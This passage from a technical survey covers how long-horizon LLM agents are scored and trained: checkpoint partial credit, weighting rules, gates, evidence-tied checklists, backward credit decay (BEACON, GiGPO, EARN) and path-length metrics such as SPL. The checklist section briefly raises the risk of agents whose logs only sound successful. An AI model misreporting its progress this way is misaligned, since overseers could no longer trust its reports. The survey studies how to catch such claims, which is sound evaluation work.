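The progress rate can also reverse a ranking. CodeLlama-34b made more progress on average than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but completed fewer tasks (7.6% against 10.0%), partly because it often failed to issue the "finish" command in tasks that used software tools. Ma and colleagues consider the progress rate's lower sensitivity to such quirks a strength. That is reasonable for a researcher studying what the model can do, but someone who wants to use the agent today would prefer the one that completes more tasks.

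Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Agent Company*, chose a rule that favors finishing. Their benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a small software firm with 175 tasks and with coworkers played by a language model. Each task has checkpoints worth a stated number of points. In one task, for example, the agent must download the code of a database program, build it and start it as a server. The score is

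S = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three of four points gets 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The fourth point takes it to 1. The last checkpoint the agent passes is therefore worth 0.625, five times as much as each of the others, and no failed attempt can reach 0.5.

The best agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. The nine-point difference is partial credit from tasks it failed, which the score counts at half value. At full value, that credit would be 18 points. Dividing this by the 69.7% of tasks it failed shows that the agent earned about 26% of the available points on them. Reserving half of the credit for completed tasks also keeps the score close to the completion rate, and the agents running on closed models rank in the same order on both.

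### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

Partial credit is most needed on tasks that almost no agent finishes. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 such tasks, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. They include reproducing published experiments, repairing data-processing software and playing long games. The team tested 17 models with a limit of 90 minutes per task. An average run took about 239 agent turns and 89 minutes.

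The benchmark uses the weighted sum R given above, with equal weights by default and more weight on the final goal where the designers thought it necessary. Some checks are pass or fail, such as whether a server responds. Others give a fraction, such as the share of hidden examples the agent's program gets right or the share of game levels won. After the agent stops, a program runs all the checks on the files and software left behind. An agent that reaches a checkpoint and later undoes that work therefore loses the credit, which it would keep under AgentBoard's maximum.

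Under strict grading, where only R = 1 counts, 10 of the 17 models completed no tasks. The team also used a looser pass mark of 0.95. Of the 782 runs, 50 (6.4%) reached it, 241 (30.8%) scored below 0.05, and 491 (62.8%) fell in between. Of those in between, 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, nearly twice as many as passed.

Partial credit can separate models that pass/fail scoring would rate the same. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both passed no tasks at the 0.95 mark, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and came within 0.2 of passing on five tasks, while Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10. The best model, Grok 4.5, averaged 0.51, passed 28.3% of tasks at the 0.95 mark and fully completed 19.6%. These scores come from the version dated October 14, 2026, which included no Claude or GPT-6 models, so they don't show what the strongest current models can do.

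Across the 17 models, the Spearman correlation between pass rate and average reward was 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that pass rate measures full completion, while average reward measures sustained progress. Chance could also explain why the rankings differ. Most of the models passed at most three tasks, so one lucky run could move a model several places in the ranking by pass rate.

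Average reward has less of this problem but is still noisy. Among the models that passed exactly one task, averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.32. If a model's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 across tasks, its average over 46 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04. A gap of 0.05 is then weak evidence that one model is better, though the gap between Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 is three times as large.

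Partial credit also helped show how runs fail. About 79% of unresolved runs hit the time limit while the agent was still working, with average rewards of only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. In 14 others, the agent stopped by itself with a reward of at least 0.75. On one legal task, seven models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. More time would help the first group but not the second, where the agents needed to check their work better. Speed also affects the score. The formula doesn't penalize late checkpoints, but a slow agent reaches fewer of them within the 90-minute limit.

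### Subtasks in whole projects

Points for subtasks can make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) presented 32 everyday projects in December, set in a simulated world of 70 web applications. A project can take thousands of steps, and later stages depend on decisions, figures and files from earlier ones. On average, 195 criteria determine which subtasks the agent has completed. The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks with minimal supporting software and 38.5% with a fuller agent program, but no configuration finished a whole project.

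The last result follows almost directly from the subtask rate. If a project had just five subtasks, and an agent had an independent 38.5% chance of completing each, it would finish fewer than 1% of projects on average, or about 0.3 out of 32.

In a more informative comparison, agents also did some of the subtasks outside their projects, graded by the same criteria. They did substantially worse on these subtasks inside the projects than alone. Their earlier mistakes may have carried over, or they may have lost track of a long job, and the comparison doesn't separate those causes. Either way, an evaluator can't estimate performance on a whole project by testing its parts separately and combining the results.

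Software development shows a similar drop. According to OpenHands' *EvoClaw*, a benchmark in which agents keep extending the same program, leading agents often score above 80% on isolated tasks, but the best overall score in the continuous setting was 38.03%. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved that score, while Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of fully resolved tasks, at 13.37%, so which system came first depended on whether progress or completion was measured.

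The table compares full completion with partial credit for the leading agent on four benchmarks. The benchmarks calculate partial credit differently, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Benchmark | Leading agent's model | Tasks completed in full | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBoard | GPT-4 | 47.9% | 70.0% |
| TheAgentCompany | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | Grok 4.5 | 19.6% | 51% |
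| HandsOffBench | Best configuration | 0% | 38.5% of subtasks |

### Whether checkpoints predict success

Partial credit is easier to defend if agents that reach more checkpoints are also more likely to finish. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) tested this on web tasks, such as finding the college where a television series was filmed and then locating it on a map. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write subgoals for each task, then checked whether attempts that completed a larger share of the subgoals were more likely to succeed.

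The share of subgoals completed had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.84. This means a randomly chosen success had a higher share than a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. The observed success rate also rose with each additional subgoal completed.

Completing every subgoal was a less reliable sign of success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded, but only 60% of successful attempts had completed them all. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two figures, was 0.68. Wang and colleagues attribute the other 40% of successes to valid routes that skip a subgoal, and conclude that subgoals work better as a gradual measure of progress than as a test of success.

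The team counted subgoals over the whole attempt, including those completed just before the end, so an AUROC of 0.84 doesn't mean that the count could predict success at the halfway point. The attempts also came from an agent that the team had trained with rewards based on such subgoals. An agent trained another way may take routes that fit the subgoals less well.

Other work suggests a weaker link. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, used only the logs to score 4,455 attempts at tool-using tasks against checklists of requirements. The scores had an AUC (the same statistic as AUROC) of 0.689. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), agents had an average partial score of at least 0.8 on 34 of 100 household tasks, but on five of those 34 they fully succeeded no more than 40% of the time. So reaching more checkpoints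 is evidence that an agent is closer to success, but the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the task and the checks.

### The choice of weights

The designer of a checkpoint score has to decide how much each checkpoint is worth, and usually no fact settles whether, for example, reproducing a bug is worth a quarter as much as repairing it or a tenth. The failed repair from the start of this section, with three of four checkpoints reached, scores 0.75 with equal weights and 0.375 under TheAgentCompany's rule.

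The way credit is weighted can change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent A always reaches exactly the first three of four checkpoints, while agent B completes 60% of its tasks in full and reaches no checkpoints on the rest. With equal weights, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.60. If the designer reserves a share w of the credit for full completion, A's score falls to 0.75 × (1 − w), while B's stays at 0.60. B overtakes A once w exceeds 0.2. TheAgentCompany sets w at 0.5, which puts B ahead by 0.60 to 0.375. An employer would probably want that ranking, but a researcher looking for the model closest to completing hard tasks might choose A.

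Designers can at least make the weights consistent. For TheAgentCompany, someone who hadn't written any of the tasks checked every point value against the importance of its checkpoint. This kind of care takes a lot of time, and building the whole benchmark took 20 people about 3,000 hours. Consistent weights can still be wrong, so it is safer to publish the completion rate beside the partial score and to check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable weights.

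An evaluator can also avoid the problem by not adding the checkpoints up. *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, by Chung, Byun and colleagues, introduces WebStep, a set of 1,800 tasks on ten purpose-made websites. Each site has a simple model of its state that records what the agent has found and done, so no one has to place milestones by hand. WebStep separately reports how often the agent found the right item (exploration) and how often it then completed the task (execution).

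Three small agents had almost the same success rates on WebStep, between 31% and 33%. Two of them, Fara and GUI-Owl, were also nearly identical on exploration and execution. The third, UI-TARS, found the right item slightly more often (46.3% against 43.6%) but then completed the task less often (50.6% against about 56%). These differences are modest, but the breakdown by skill shows larger ones. On the housing site, OpenAI's agent was 23.7 percentage points better than Qwen3.5 at final actions such as sending a rental request, but 15.6 points worse at using the search filters. A developer can act on that information without deciding how much credit using a filter should earn. The approach requires a specially built website, so it can't be applied directly to ordinary sites.

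### Routes that miss a checkpoint

An experienced programmer may recognize the bug from the report, open the right file and fix the bug without reproducing it first. With equal weights, an agent that skips that checkpoint loses a quarter of its score even though its repair is perfect. The same objection applies to grading an agent on a fixed order of tool calls, and the missing 40% in the study by Wang and colleagues suggests that it matters in practice.

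AgentBoard dealt with the problem by editing about 5% of its tasks so that each goal had a single sequence of subgoals. Agents could still take detours between subgoals, but the method is no use for real work, where the evaluator can't rewrite the job so that there is only one way to do it.

Checking results gives an agent more freedom in how it completes a task than checking its actions does. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench inspects only what exists at the end, so an agent can produce the required files in any order. TheAgentCompany also inspects browsing histories and sequences of actions in some tasks, which makes it more likely to mark down an unusual but valid route. The order of steps often doesn't matter. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani et al., 2026) gives the example of a trip for which the agent must reserve a flight and a hotel. Reserving the hotel first should not change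 the score, and it doesn't if the score is the share of subgoals completed.

Another remedy is to use final success to correct the checkpoint scores. Qin and colleagues link most of their checklist items to tests in the benchmark's official grader. When an attempt passes the grader, a program marks all the linked items as satisfied, even if they seemed unmet in the log. This protects successful attempts, but a failed attempt that got far along an unusual route can still get too little credit.

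### Checks that are too easy

Easy checks raise everyone's score and make good and bad agents look alike. For example, GPT-4 completed 39.0% of AgentBoard's online-shopping tasks and Lemur-70b only 11.6%, but their progress rates were 76.5% and 71.8%. Progress rate measured closeness to the goal, and both models usually got fairly close.

An agent can pass some checks by doing nothing. *LOLPlay* (2026), which tests agents on the video game League of Legends, includes subgoals that require an agent to preserve a condition, such as staying alive or leaving an ability unlearned. Passing them doesn't show that the agent can fight or find its way around. On tasks about developing a character, agents met 55.5% of subgoals but completed only 23.5% of tasks. Overall, they passed 25 of the 36 checks for learning abilities, but none of the 45 that required killing an opponent or the 27 that required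 helping a teammate kill one.

Designers can give such checks little weight. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the checks visible to the agent cover command behavior, file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the reward depends on hidden cases with harder inputs, such as missing values, renamed fields or rotated images. There, 31% of runs scored below 0.05, which suggests that an agent gets very little credit for merely starting. An evaluator can test this by scoring an agent that does nothing. Qin and colleagues tried their checklists on four attempts with no substantive work, and all four scored 0.

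A stronger remedy is a gate, a check that the agent must pass before any partial credit counts. With J gates, each worth 1 or 0, the score becomes

S = g_1 × g_2 × … × g_J × R

ThinkingBox in effect makes every check a gate, since one failure sets the whole score to 0. A more selective design uses gates only for conditions without which the other work has no value. A sensible gate for the traveler whose agent cancels one hotel booking before making another is that the traveler still has a room at the end. In the bug repair, the evaluator might give no credit unless the program still starts.

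If agents rarely pass a gate, most attempts score 0 and the evaluator can't tell them apart, which is part of the problem checkpoints were meant to solve. Gates are therefore best suited to serious harm and basic requirements, and are a poor choice for the hardest part of a task. Reserving half the score for full completion, as TheAgentCompany does, works better there because it lowers the score of an unfinished attempt without reducing it to 0.

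### Checklists tied to evidence

Even a well-chosen checkpoint is worth little if the grader takes the agent's word for having reached it. This risk is greatest when the grader is a language model, since it may reward a log that only sounds successful. Qin and colleagues designed their checklists to reduce this risk. People write general rules once, and a language model follows them to turn each task's instructions and official grader into a checklist of 4 to 15 items. Every item must include an exact quotation from the instructions. The checklist is final before anyone scores an attempt, so the model can't adapt it to what an agent did.

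A second language model then marks each item "yes", "no" or "abstain". Only tool outputs and file contents shown in the log count as evidence, not the agent's own claims. The score is the share of "yes" marks among the "yes" and "no" marks, so missing evidence doesn't count as failure. To test whether the marks depended on the evidence, the team took items marked "yes" and replaced the decisive value in the log with a plausible wrong one. The model changed its mark to "no" in 73.5% of cases, abstained in 4.6%, and still accepted the item in roughly a fifth.

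A scorer can count the official result as one more item. In one spreadsheet task, the log supported all nine items, but the official grader rejected the saved file. Counting that failure lowers the score from 9/9 to 9/10, or 0.9, so a failed attempt can't get a perfect score. This limit is much looser than TheAgentCompany's, which would keep the same attempt below 0.5.

When annotators compared attempts at the same task, 96 attempts in all, checklist scores also matched their preferences 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a language model's single overall rating. The checklist's advantage in separating official passes from failures was less certain. When both methods scored the same attempts, the checklist's AUC was 0.056 higher, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.002 to 0.118) just includes zero.

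Checklists can detect changes that pass rates miss. One study compared pairs of attempts, one with a "skill" (a packaged set of instructions for a type of work) and one without. In 879 pairs, both attempts failed, so the pass rate showed no effect. Yet the skill raised the checklist score by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and lowered it by more than 0.10 in 18.7%.

The method works less well where the log contains little evidence of whether the work is correct. On SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, the grading model abstained on 42.1% of items, and in 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed attempt, both attempts got the same score. In one pair, both attempts met all three requirements taken from the bug report and scored 1.00. Only the official tests showed that one of the repairs was wrong, and including their result lowered its score to 0.75.

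## Letting credit decay backward from each milestone

Training an agent requires choosing which actions to make more likely, as well as knowing which checkpoints it reached. If the agent reproduces the bug at step 6, the training program needs a rule for sharing the credit among the six steps. Backward credit decay gives the most to step 6 and a little less with each step back.

One argument for decaying credit is that actions close to a milestone are more likely to have caused it. For example, a command that reproduces a bug leads directly to that result, while a file listing four steps earlier could have led to many other results, depending on what the agent did next. Decay also encourages short routes, because an action gets more credit if it leads to the milestone in three steps than in ten.

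Milestones make decay less severe. With a single reward at step 200 and γ = 0.95, the first step gets about 0.00004 of that reward. With a milestone every ten steps, every step gets at least 0.63 of the next milestone's reward.

The evidence in this section concerns training, except for EARN, a method that uses decaying credit to guide an agent without changing its model.

### How BEACON divides the credit

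*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan et al., May 2026) introduced BEACON, a training method that combines milestones with backward decay. It first detects milestones in the environment's responses. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, a milestone is a change such as picking up or heating an object. In WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, it is a move to a page closer to the right product. In ScienceWorld, which has 30 types of virtual experiment, the environment's responses already identify the subgoals. Nobody has to label individual steps, but someone who knows the environment has to write the detector.

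BEACON then cuts each attempt into segments that end at milestones. If a segment ends at step t_k, the action at step t gets

r_t = R × γ^(t_k − t)

where R is the reward for the milestone and γ is 0.95. Steps after the last milestone get 0. An attempt that reproduces the bug but never repairs it therefore still earns something for the steps that reproduced it.

Next, BEACON compares the segment with the same segment in other attempts at the task, counting only attempts that reached the milestone. It finds the average reward per step in each of those segments, averages the results, and subtracts that figure from r_t. The difference is the segment advantage. Because the comparison stops at the milestone, a botched repair doesn't lower the segment advantage of the steps that reproduced the bug. BEACON finally adds the advantage that GRPO would give the whole attempt:

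A_t = A_attempt + λ × A_segment

with λ set to 1. The table works through a six-step segment with R = 1, assuming that every attempt in the group took six steps to reach the milestone. The average reward per step is then 0.88.

| Step in segment | Reward | Segment advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.81 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.86 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 0.95 | +0.07 |
| 6 | 1.00 | +0.12 |

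Although the segment succeeded and every step has a positive reward, the first three steps have a negative segment advantage solely because of their position.

The comparison is more useful when attempts differ in length. Suppose one attempt reaches the milestone in three steps and another in six. Their average rewards per step are 0.95 and 0.88, so the baseline is about 0.92. The advantages add up to +0.10 for the short segment and −0.20 for the long one. The first step gets −0.01 in the short segment and −0.14 in the long one. Training therefore favors the shorter route.

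BEACON assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, how it got there has little effect on what follows. Wang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this is only approximately true when time or resources carry over. For example, an agent that reproduces the bug by deleting a configuration file reaches the milestone but makes the repair harder, and the segment comparison doesn't penalize the agent for that.

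### BEACON's results

The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, after training with BEACON, GRPO or GiGPO. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions taken from identical states. Long tasks are those whose shortest solution takes more than seven steps.

| Method | ALFWorld, all tasks | ALFWorld, long tasks | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 53.5% | 21.1% | 56.8% |
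| GiGPO | 86.1% | 79.5% | 25.8% | 65.0% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 92.9% | 45.3% | 75.6% |

BEACON also came first with the 7B version of the model, though by a smaller margin. On ALFWorld it reached 94.5%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO.

These figures are less precise than they look. Wang, Yan and colleagues used one random seed and evaluated each model on 128 tasks. The results for long tasks are identical to those for one task type, which requires the agent to pick up two objects. Thirteen successes in 14 tasks would give the reported 92.9%. If the group is that small, one more failure would have lowered the rate by seven points.

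BEACON's comparison with its baselines may also be unfair. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reported the same GRPO and GiGPO figures for ALFWorld and WebShop a year earlier. Its runs allowed 50 steps per household task and prompts of 2,048 tokens, whereas BEACON's settings list 30 steps and 7,000 tokens. If the baseline figures come from those runs, the methods were not tested under the same conditions. The table also omits the GiGPO variant that did better on WebShop, which reached 67.4%.

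According to Wang, Yan and colleagues, BEACON raised the share of usable samples from 23.7% under GRPO to 82.0%. They argue that GRPO wastes attempts that reach a milestone but fail the task, which made up 39% of its samples at the end of training. But GRPO still learns from a failed attempt when others in its group succeed. Partial successes made up only 13% of BEACON's samples, so most of the rise probably came from attempts that completed the task.

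A fairer measure is the share of samples with an advantage close to zero, since the agent learns almost nothing from them. During training, this share fell from nearly 100% to about 55% under GRPO and from 45% to about 10% under BEACON, so by this measure too, BEACON makes much better use of its attempts.

### What the decay adds

Wang, Yan and colleagues also removed or altered parts of BEACON to see which ones mattered. The table gives success rates for the 1.5B model.

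| Training rule | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Full BEACON, γ = 0.95 | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| γ = 0 | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| γ = 1 | 71.8% | 64.1% |
| Half the milestones ignored | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| Segments cut at random | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| No whole-attempt advantage | 23.4% | 67.9% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |

Splitting attempts at random points gained almost nothing over GRPO, so the milestones have to mark meaningful steps in the task. But milestone credit can't replace the outcome reward. Without the whole-attempt advantage, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, which Wang, Yan and colleagues attribute to actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later.

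Setting γ to 0, the steepest possible decay, lowered performance by 10.2 points on ALFWorld and 13.5 on WebShop. At that setting, only the step that completes the milestone gets a reward, so the comparison suggests that spreading credit over earlier steps helps, but it doesn't show that steps nearer the milestone should get more.

Setting γ to 1 gives every step in a completed segment the same reward, R. In Wang, Yan and colleagues' formula, the average is then also R, so the segment advantage is 0 and only GRPO remains. The poor result on ALFWorld therefore doesn't test equal credit within segments, although they attribute it to equal credit hiding the difference between critical and preparatory actions.

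This variant should therefore perform like GRPO, yet it scored 7.3 points higher on WebShop. Either the code differs from the published formula, or differences in settings and chance can produce gaps of that size. In the second case, the gains over γ = 0 are also less certain.

A better control would keep the rewards in each segment but shuffle them among its steps. Short segments would still have a higher average reward, so the preference for short routes would remain, but a step's credit would no longer depend on how close it is to the milestone. Without such a test, BEACON's results support milestone-based training more strongly than they support decay.

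The tasks are also short for this purpose, with a limit of 30 steps on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and 15 on WebShop. If milestones were 50 steps apart, the first action of a segment would get only 8% of the reward.

### Comparing actions from the same state

GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) decays credit without requiring milestones. Like GRPO, it runs a group of attempts at one task (eight in the experiments by Feng and colleagues) and compares their total rewards. It then finds states that occur more than once, such as the same page of search results, and calculates the discounted return for each action taken from them, with γ = 0.95. The step advantage is this return minus the average for all actions from the same state, and one variant also divides by the standard deviation. GiGPO adds the step advantage to the advantage of the whole attempt.

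Feng and colleagues give an example from WebShop. In one attempt, the agent clicks the second product on a page, finds that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first product and succeeds. In another, it clicks through to the next page and fails. Suppose the successful purchase earns 1 and comes one step after the right click and three steps after the wrong one. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the return is 0.95 for the right click, 0.86 for the wrong click and 0 for clicking through to the next page. Without discounting, both product clicks in the successful attempt would have a return of 1.

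In this case, an action's closeness to the milestone is a reasonable guide to whether it helped reach it. The agent came back to the same page after the wrong click, so that click seems to have only caused a delay, unless the agent learned something from it, such as a price to compare. But the correction is mild. The average of the three returns is 0.60, so the wrong click still gets a positive step advantage of 0.25, compared with 0.35 for the right one.

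Over three random seeds, the two GiGPO variants reached 86.1% and 86.7% on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, and 65.0% and 67.4% on WebShop. The extra calculation took about half a second of a six-minute training round. Removing the step advantage lowered performance, but Feng and colleagues did not report results for different values of γ, so the benefit could come mostly from comparing actions in the same state.

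GiGPO depends on states recurring. On ALFWorld, over 65% of distinct states occurred more than once, partly because agents wandered in loops. If no state recurs, GiGPO becomes GRPO. This seriously limits its use in software work, where two attempts soon produce different files and terminal output. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states, which would require a way to tell which differences matter. *State2State* (2026) tested GiGPO as an alternative training method, and *TAPO* (2026) describes it as a way to distinguish steps that GRPO treats alike.

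### GEM's tests of the discount factor

Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) tested the discount factor more directly in *GEM*, a collection of environments for training agents. In one environment, the agent guesses a number from 1 to 50 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and needs at most six guesses.

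The team trained a 1.7B model with REINFORCE, a basic method that weights each action by its return, and standardized the returns across each batch. Agents trained with lower values of γ took fewer turns. In the published examples, the agent trained at γ = 0.9 used binary search, while the one trained at γ = 0.999 repeated an earlier guess and used all ten turns.

At γ = 0.9, a correct answer on turn 10 is worth about 34% less than one on turn 6, but at γ = 0.999 it is worth only 0.4% less. Liu and colleagues conclude that the second agent had too little reason to finish early. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent never gave the right answer in that example, and even an undiscounted reward is higher for success than for failure. The lower γ may also have made a good strategy easier to learn.

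Liu and colleagues write that the usual multi-turn version of GRPO treats the whole interaction as a single action. This leaves no later steps to discount, so γ is effectively fixed at 1. Setting γ below 1 would encourage efficiency, but they call this incentive incompatible with GRPO and note that other teams limit the number of turns instead.

GRPO in its usual form doesn't discount rewards, but it can be adapted to do so. A designer could reduce the final reward according to the attempt's length before GRPO compares the group, although every step would still share one advantage. GiGPO goes further by adding discounted returns for individual steps to GRPO's comparison.

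The experiment shows that discounting can help an agent find a faster strategy, in a small game where the faster strategy is also the better one. It doesn't test whether decay identifies the actions that mattered. Liu and colleagues used γ = 0.9 only for games and question answering, and γ = 1 for their other environments.

### EARN: decay without training

*Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same decay to an agent whose model never changes. The paper's method, EARN, has the agent attempt a task repeatedly and stores credits for its actions in memory. After each attempt, EARN passes a signal backward from every score increase, discounted with γ = 0.95. The signal starts at 1 for progress beyond what earlier attempts repeatedly achieved, and lower for progress the agent has already made.

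When the agent meets a similar situation again, the model proposes five actions with confidence scores. EARN then raises the probability of actions with more credit. If one action has one standardized unit more credit than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.1. In one text adventure, accumulated credits raised the probability of going north from 0.60 to 0.76.

Sun and colleagues tested EARN on text adventures, ScienceWorld and a survival game, and measured the average score over the last four attempts. EARN came first or tied for first in 31 of 33 combinations of task and number of attempts. But EARN also replays successful action sequences in the last four attempts, and it has a second form of credit, taken from the best attempt in each block of five, that decreases linearly with distance.

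Removing EARN's exponentially decaying credit lowered the average score from 20.8 to 16.5 in one text adventure but raised it from 4.0 to 5.0 in another. Removing either the replay or the second form of credit lowered the score in both games. EARN shows that decaying credit can work without training, but most of its advantage seems to come from its other components.

### When the decisive action came early

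The main weakness of backward decay, as with eligibility traces, is that it assigns credit by distance in steps, which is a poor guide to what caused the success. Suppose two attempts to fix a bug both reach the next milestone, passing the project's own tests, at step 12. In the first, the agent opens the right file at step 2 and spends the remaining steps on a difficult edit. In the second, it opens the wrong file at step 2 and edits it until step 8, then finds the right file and fixes the bug. Backward decay gives step 2 the same credit in both attempts.

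With γ = 0.95, step 2 gets 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, of the reward in both attempts, even though it was the right choice in one and the wrong choice in the other. The useless edit at step 8 gets 0.81, more than opening the right file did. If BEACON compares only these two attempts, the average reward per step is 0.77, so step 2 gets a segment advantage of −0.17 in each and the useless edit gets +0.05. If both attempts go on to succeed, the whole-attempt advantage is 0 and doesn't correct this.

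Defenders of decay can reply that training uses many attempts and that opening the wrong file usually delays the agent. If agents that open the right file at step 2 typically pass the tests at step 6, that choice earns 0.81 on average, compared with 0.60 for opening the wrong file. GiGPO would make this comparison directly if both choices were made from the same state.

The reply works when good decisions lead to faster results, but it fails when their benefits take longer to appear, as when an agent reads the documentation before editing. It also helps little when an early choice determines whether the agent succeeds but not how soon.

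The distortion can be worse when penalties also decay backward, as EARN's penalties for fatal mistakes do. Suppose choosing the wrong file at step 2 leads to a penalty of −1 at step 20. The choice gets −0.40, while a sensible attempt to recover at step 19 gets −0.95, so the agent learns to avoid the recovery more strongly than the mistake.

A hand-designed reward avoids the problem when someone can check an early action directly. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, trained a 7B model to answer trivia questions with one Wikipedia search. They argue that a good early query is crucial. The first turn earned 0.2 for a working search and another 0.5 if the results contained the answer. The final answer had separate rewards, including 1 for an exact match.

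The team calculated a separate advantage for each set of rewards. The first turn was credited with both advantages combined, and the second turn with only the one from the final rewards. Credit did not decay with distance. The trained agent gave exact answers 50% of the time, compared with 33% when the team added all the rewards and gave both turns the same advantage. Since the rewards were the same, this is good evidence that assigning them to the correct turn helped.

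With only the final rewards, the agent gradually stopped searching and its exact-match rate fell to 0, below the untrained model's 5%. This is weaker evidence about outcome rewards in general, because the ThinkingBox training run improved an agent using outcome rewards alone. Zeng and colleagues' design also required knowing the correct answer in advance so that a program could look for it in the search results. The agent searched only once before answering, so the program never had to identify which of several earlier actions deserved credit.

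## Scores that fall as the agent takes more steps

An evaluator may also want to know how quickly an agent got its result. Suppose two agents repair the same bug, one in ten steps and the other in sixty. Both get the same score under outcome scoring or plain checkpoint scoring. But the second agent cost more to run, kept its user waiting longer, and risked breaking something with every extra command.

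Speed can also be a sign of understanding. In a small project, an agent can find a faulty function by searching the code for the error message or by opening every file in turn, but only the search is practical with 20,000 files. In 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, made a similar argument for counting actions, saying that the count shows how efficiently a test taker turns information from an unfamiliar environment into a working strategy.

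The scores discussed here are for evaluating finished agents, not for training them.

### Success weighted by path length

Robotics researchers faced this problem with robots that reached their destination only after wandering around the building. A working group recommended a standard measure, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, called success weighted by path length (SPL). Over N test runs,

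SPL = (1/N) × sum over i of S_i × ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

where S_i is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 otherwise, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and p_i is the length of the path the robot took. Suppose a robot makes four trips for which the shortest path is 10 meters. It reaches the goal after 10, 12.5 and 20 meters, and fails once. The trips score 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the SPL is 0.575, while the success rate is 0.75.

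A robot that takes the shortest path but succeeds only half the time has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. A hospital that needs medicines delivered would not consider these robots equally good. Anderson and colleagues wanted a single main measure but encouraged researchers to also report others, such as the distribution of path ratios and the number of collisions.

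The shortest path is also a hard standard because it is calculated from a map, while the robot may never have seen the building. The working group expected an SPL of 0.5 to be a good score in an unfamiliar, reasonably complex environment, and suggested measuring people's SPL for comparison.

SPL became the usual measure, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls it a key metric. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) listed four of SPL's well-known faults but recommended that researchers keep using it until there was a better measure.

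Two of the faults come from counting success as all or nothing. A robot that travels 30 meters and stops just outside the goal area gets the same 0 as one that never moves. All-or-nothing scoring also makes SPL noisy. Suppose a robot drives an almost perfect route every time, but its imprecise motors stop it just inside the goal area on half its runs and just outside on the rest. Its scores jump between about 1 and 0 although its behavior barely changes. After 100 runs, its average score still has a standard error of about 0.05.

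SPL scores also can't be compared across sets of trips with different lengths. A one-meter detour lowers the score to 0.67 on a two-meter trip, but only to 0.95 on a 20-meter trip. Finally, SPL doesn't penalize turning in place. A robot can stop and spin around to look at the whole room any number of times without lowering its score, because spinning doesn't lengthen its path.

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, proposed replacing distance with time:

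SCT = S × T / max(C, T)

Here C is the time the robot took, and T is the shortest possible time for a robot that moves the same way. The shortest path isn't always the fastest. The simulated robots drove at up to 0.25 meters per second and turned at up to 10 degrees per second, so turning 90 degrees on the spot took at least nine seconds, long enough to drive 2.25 meters. A robot that can steer while driving may save time by taking a wide curve, but its SPL is lower because of the extra distance. In a real apartment, a robot trained to steer this way was 35% faster than one that stopped to turn, although both had the same top speeds.

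With completion time, turning lowers the score, but success is still all or nothing, so near misses score 0 and the average is still noisy. The evaluator also needs a planning program to estimate T for each type of robot. Since T depends on the robot, a slow robot and a fast one can both score 1, so the score doesn't help someone choose between them.

### ARC-AGI-3's squared ratio

The ARC Prize Foundation adapted SPL for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 turn-based games played on a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, which the agent must complete in order.

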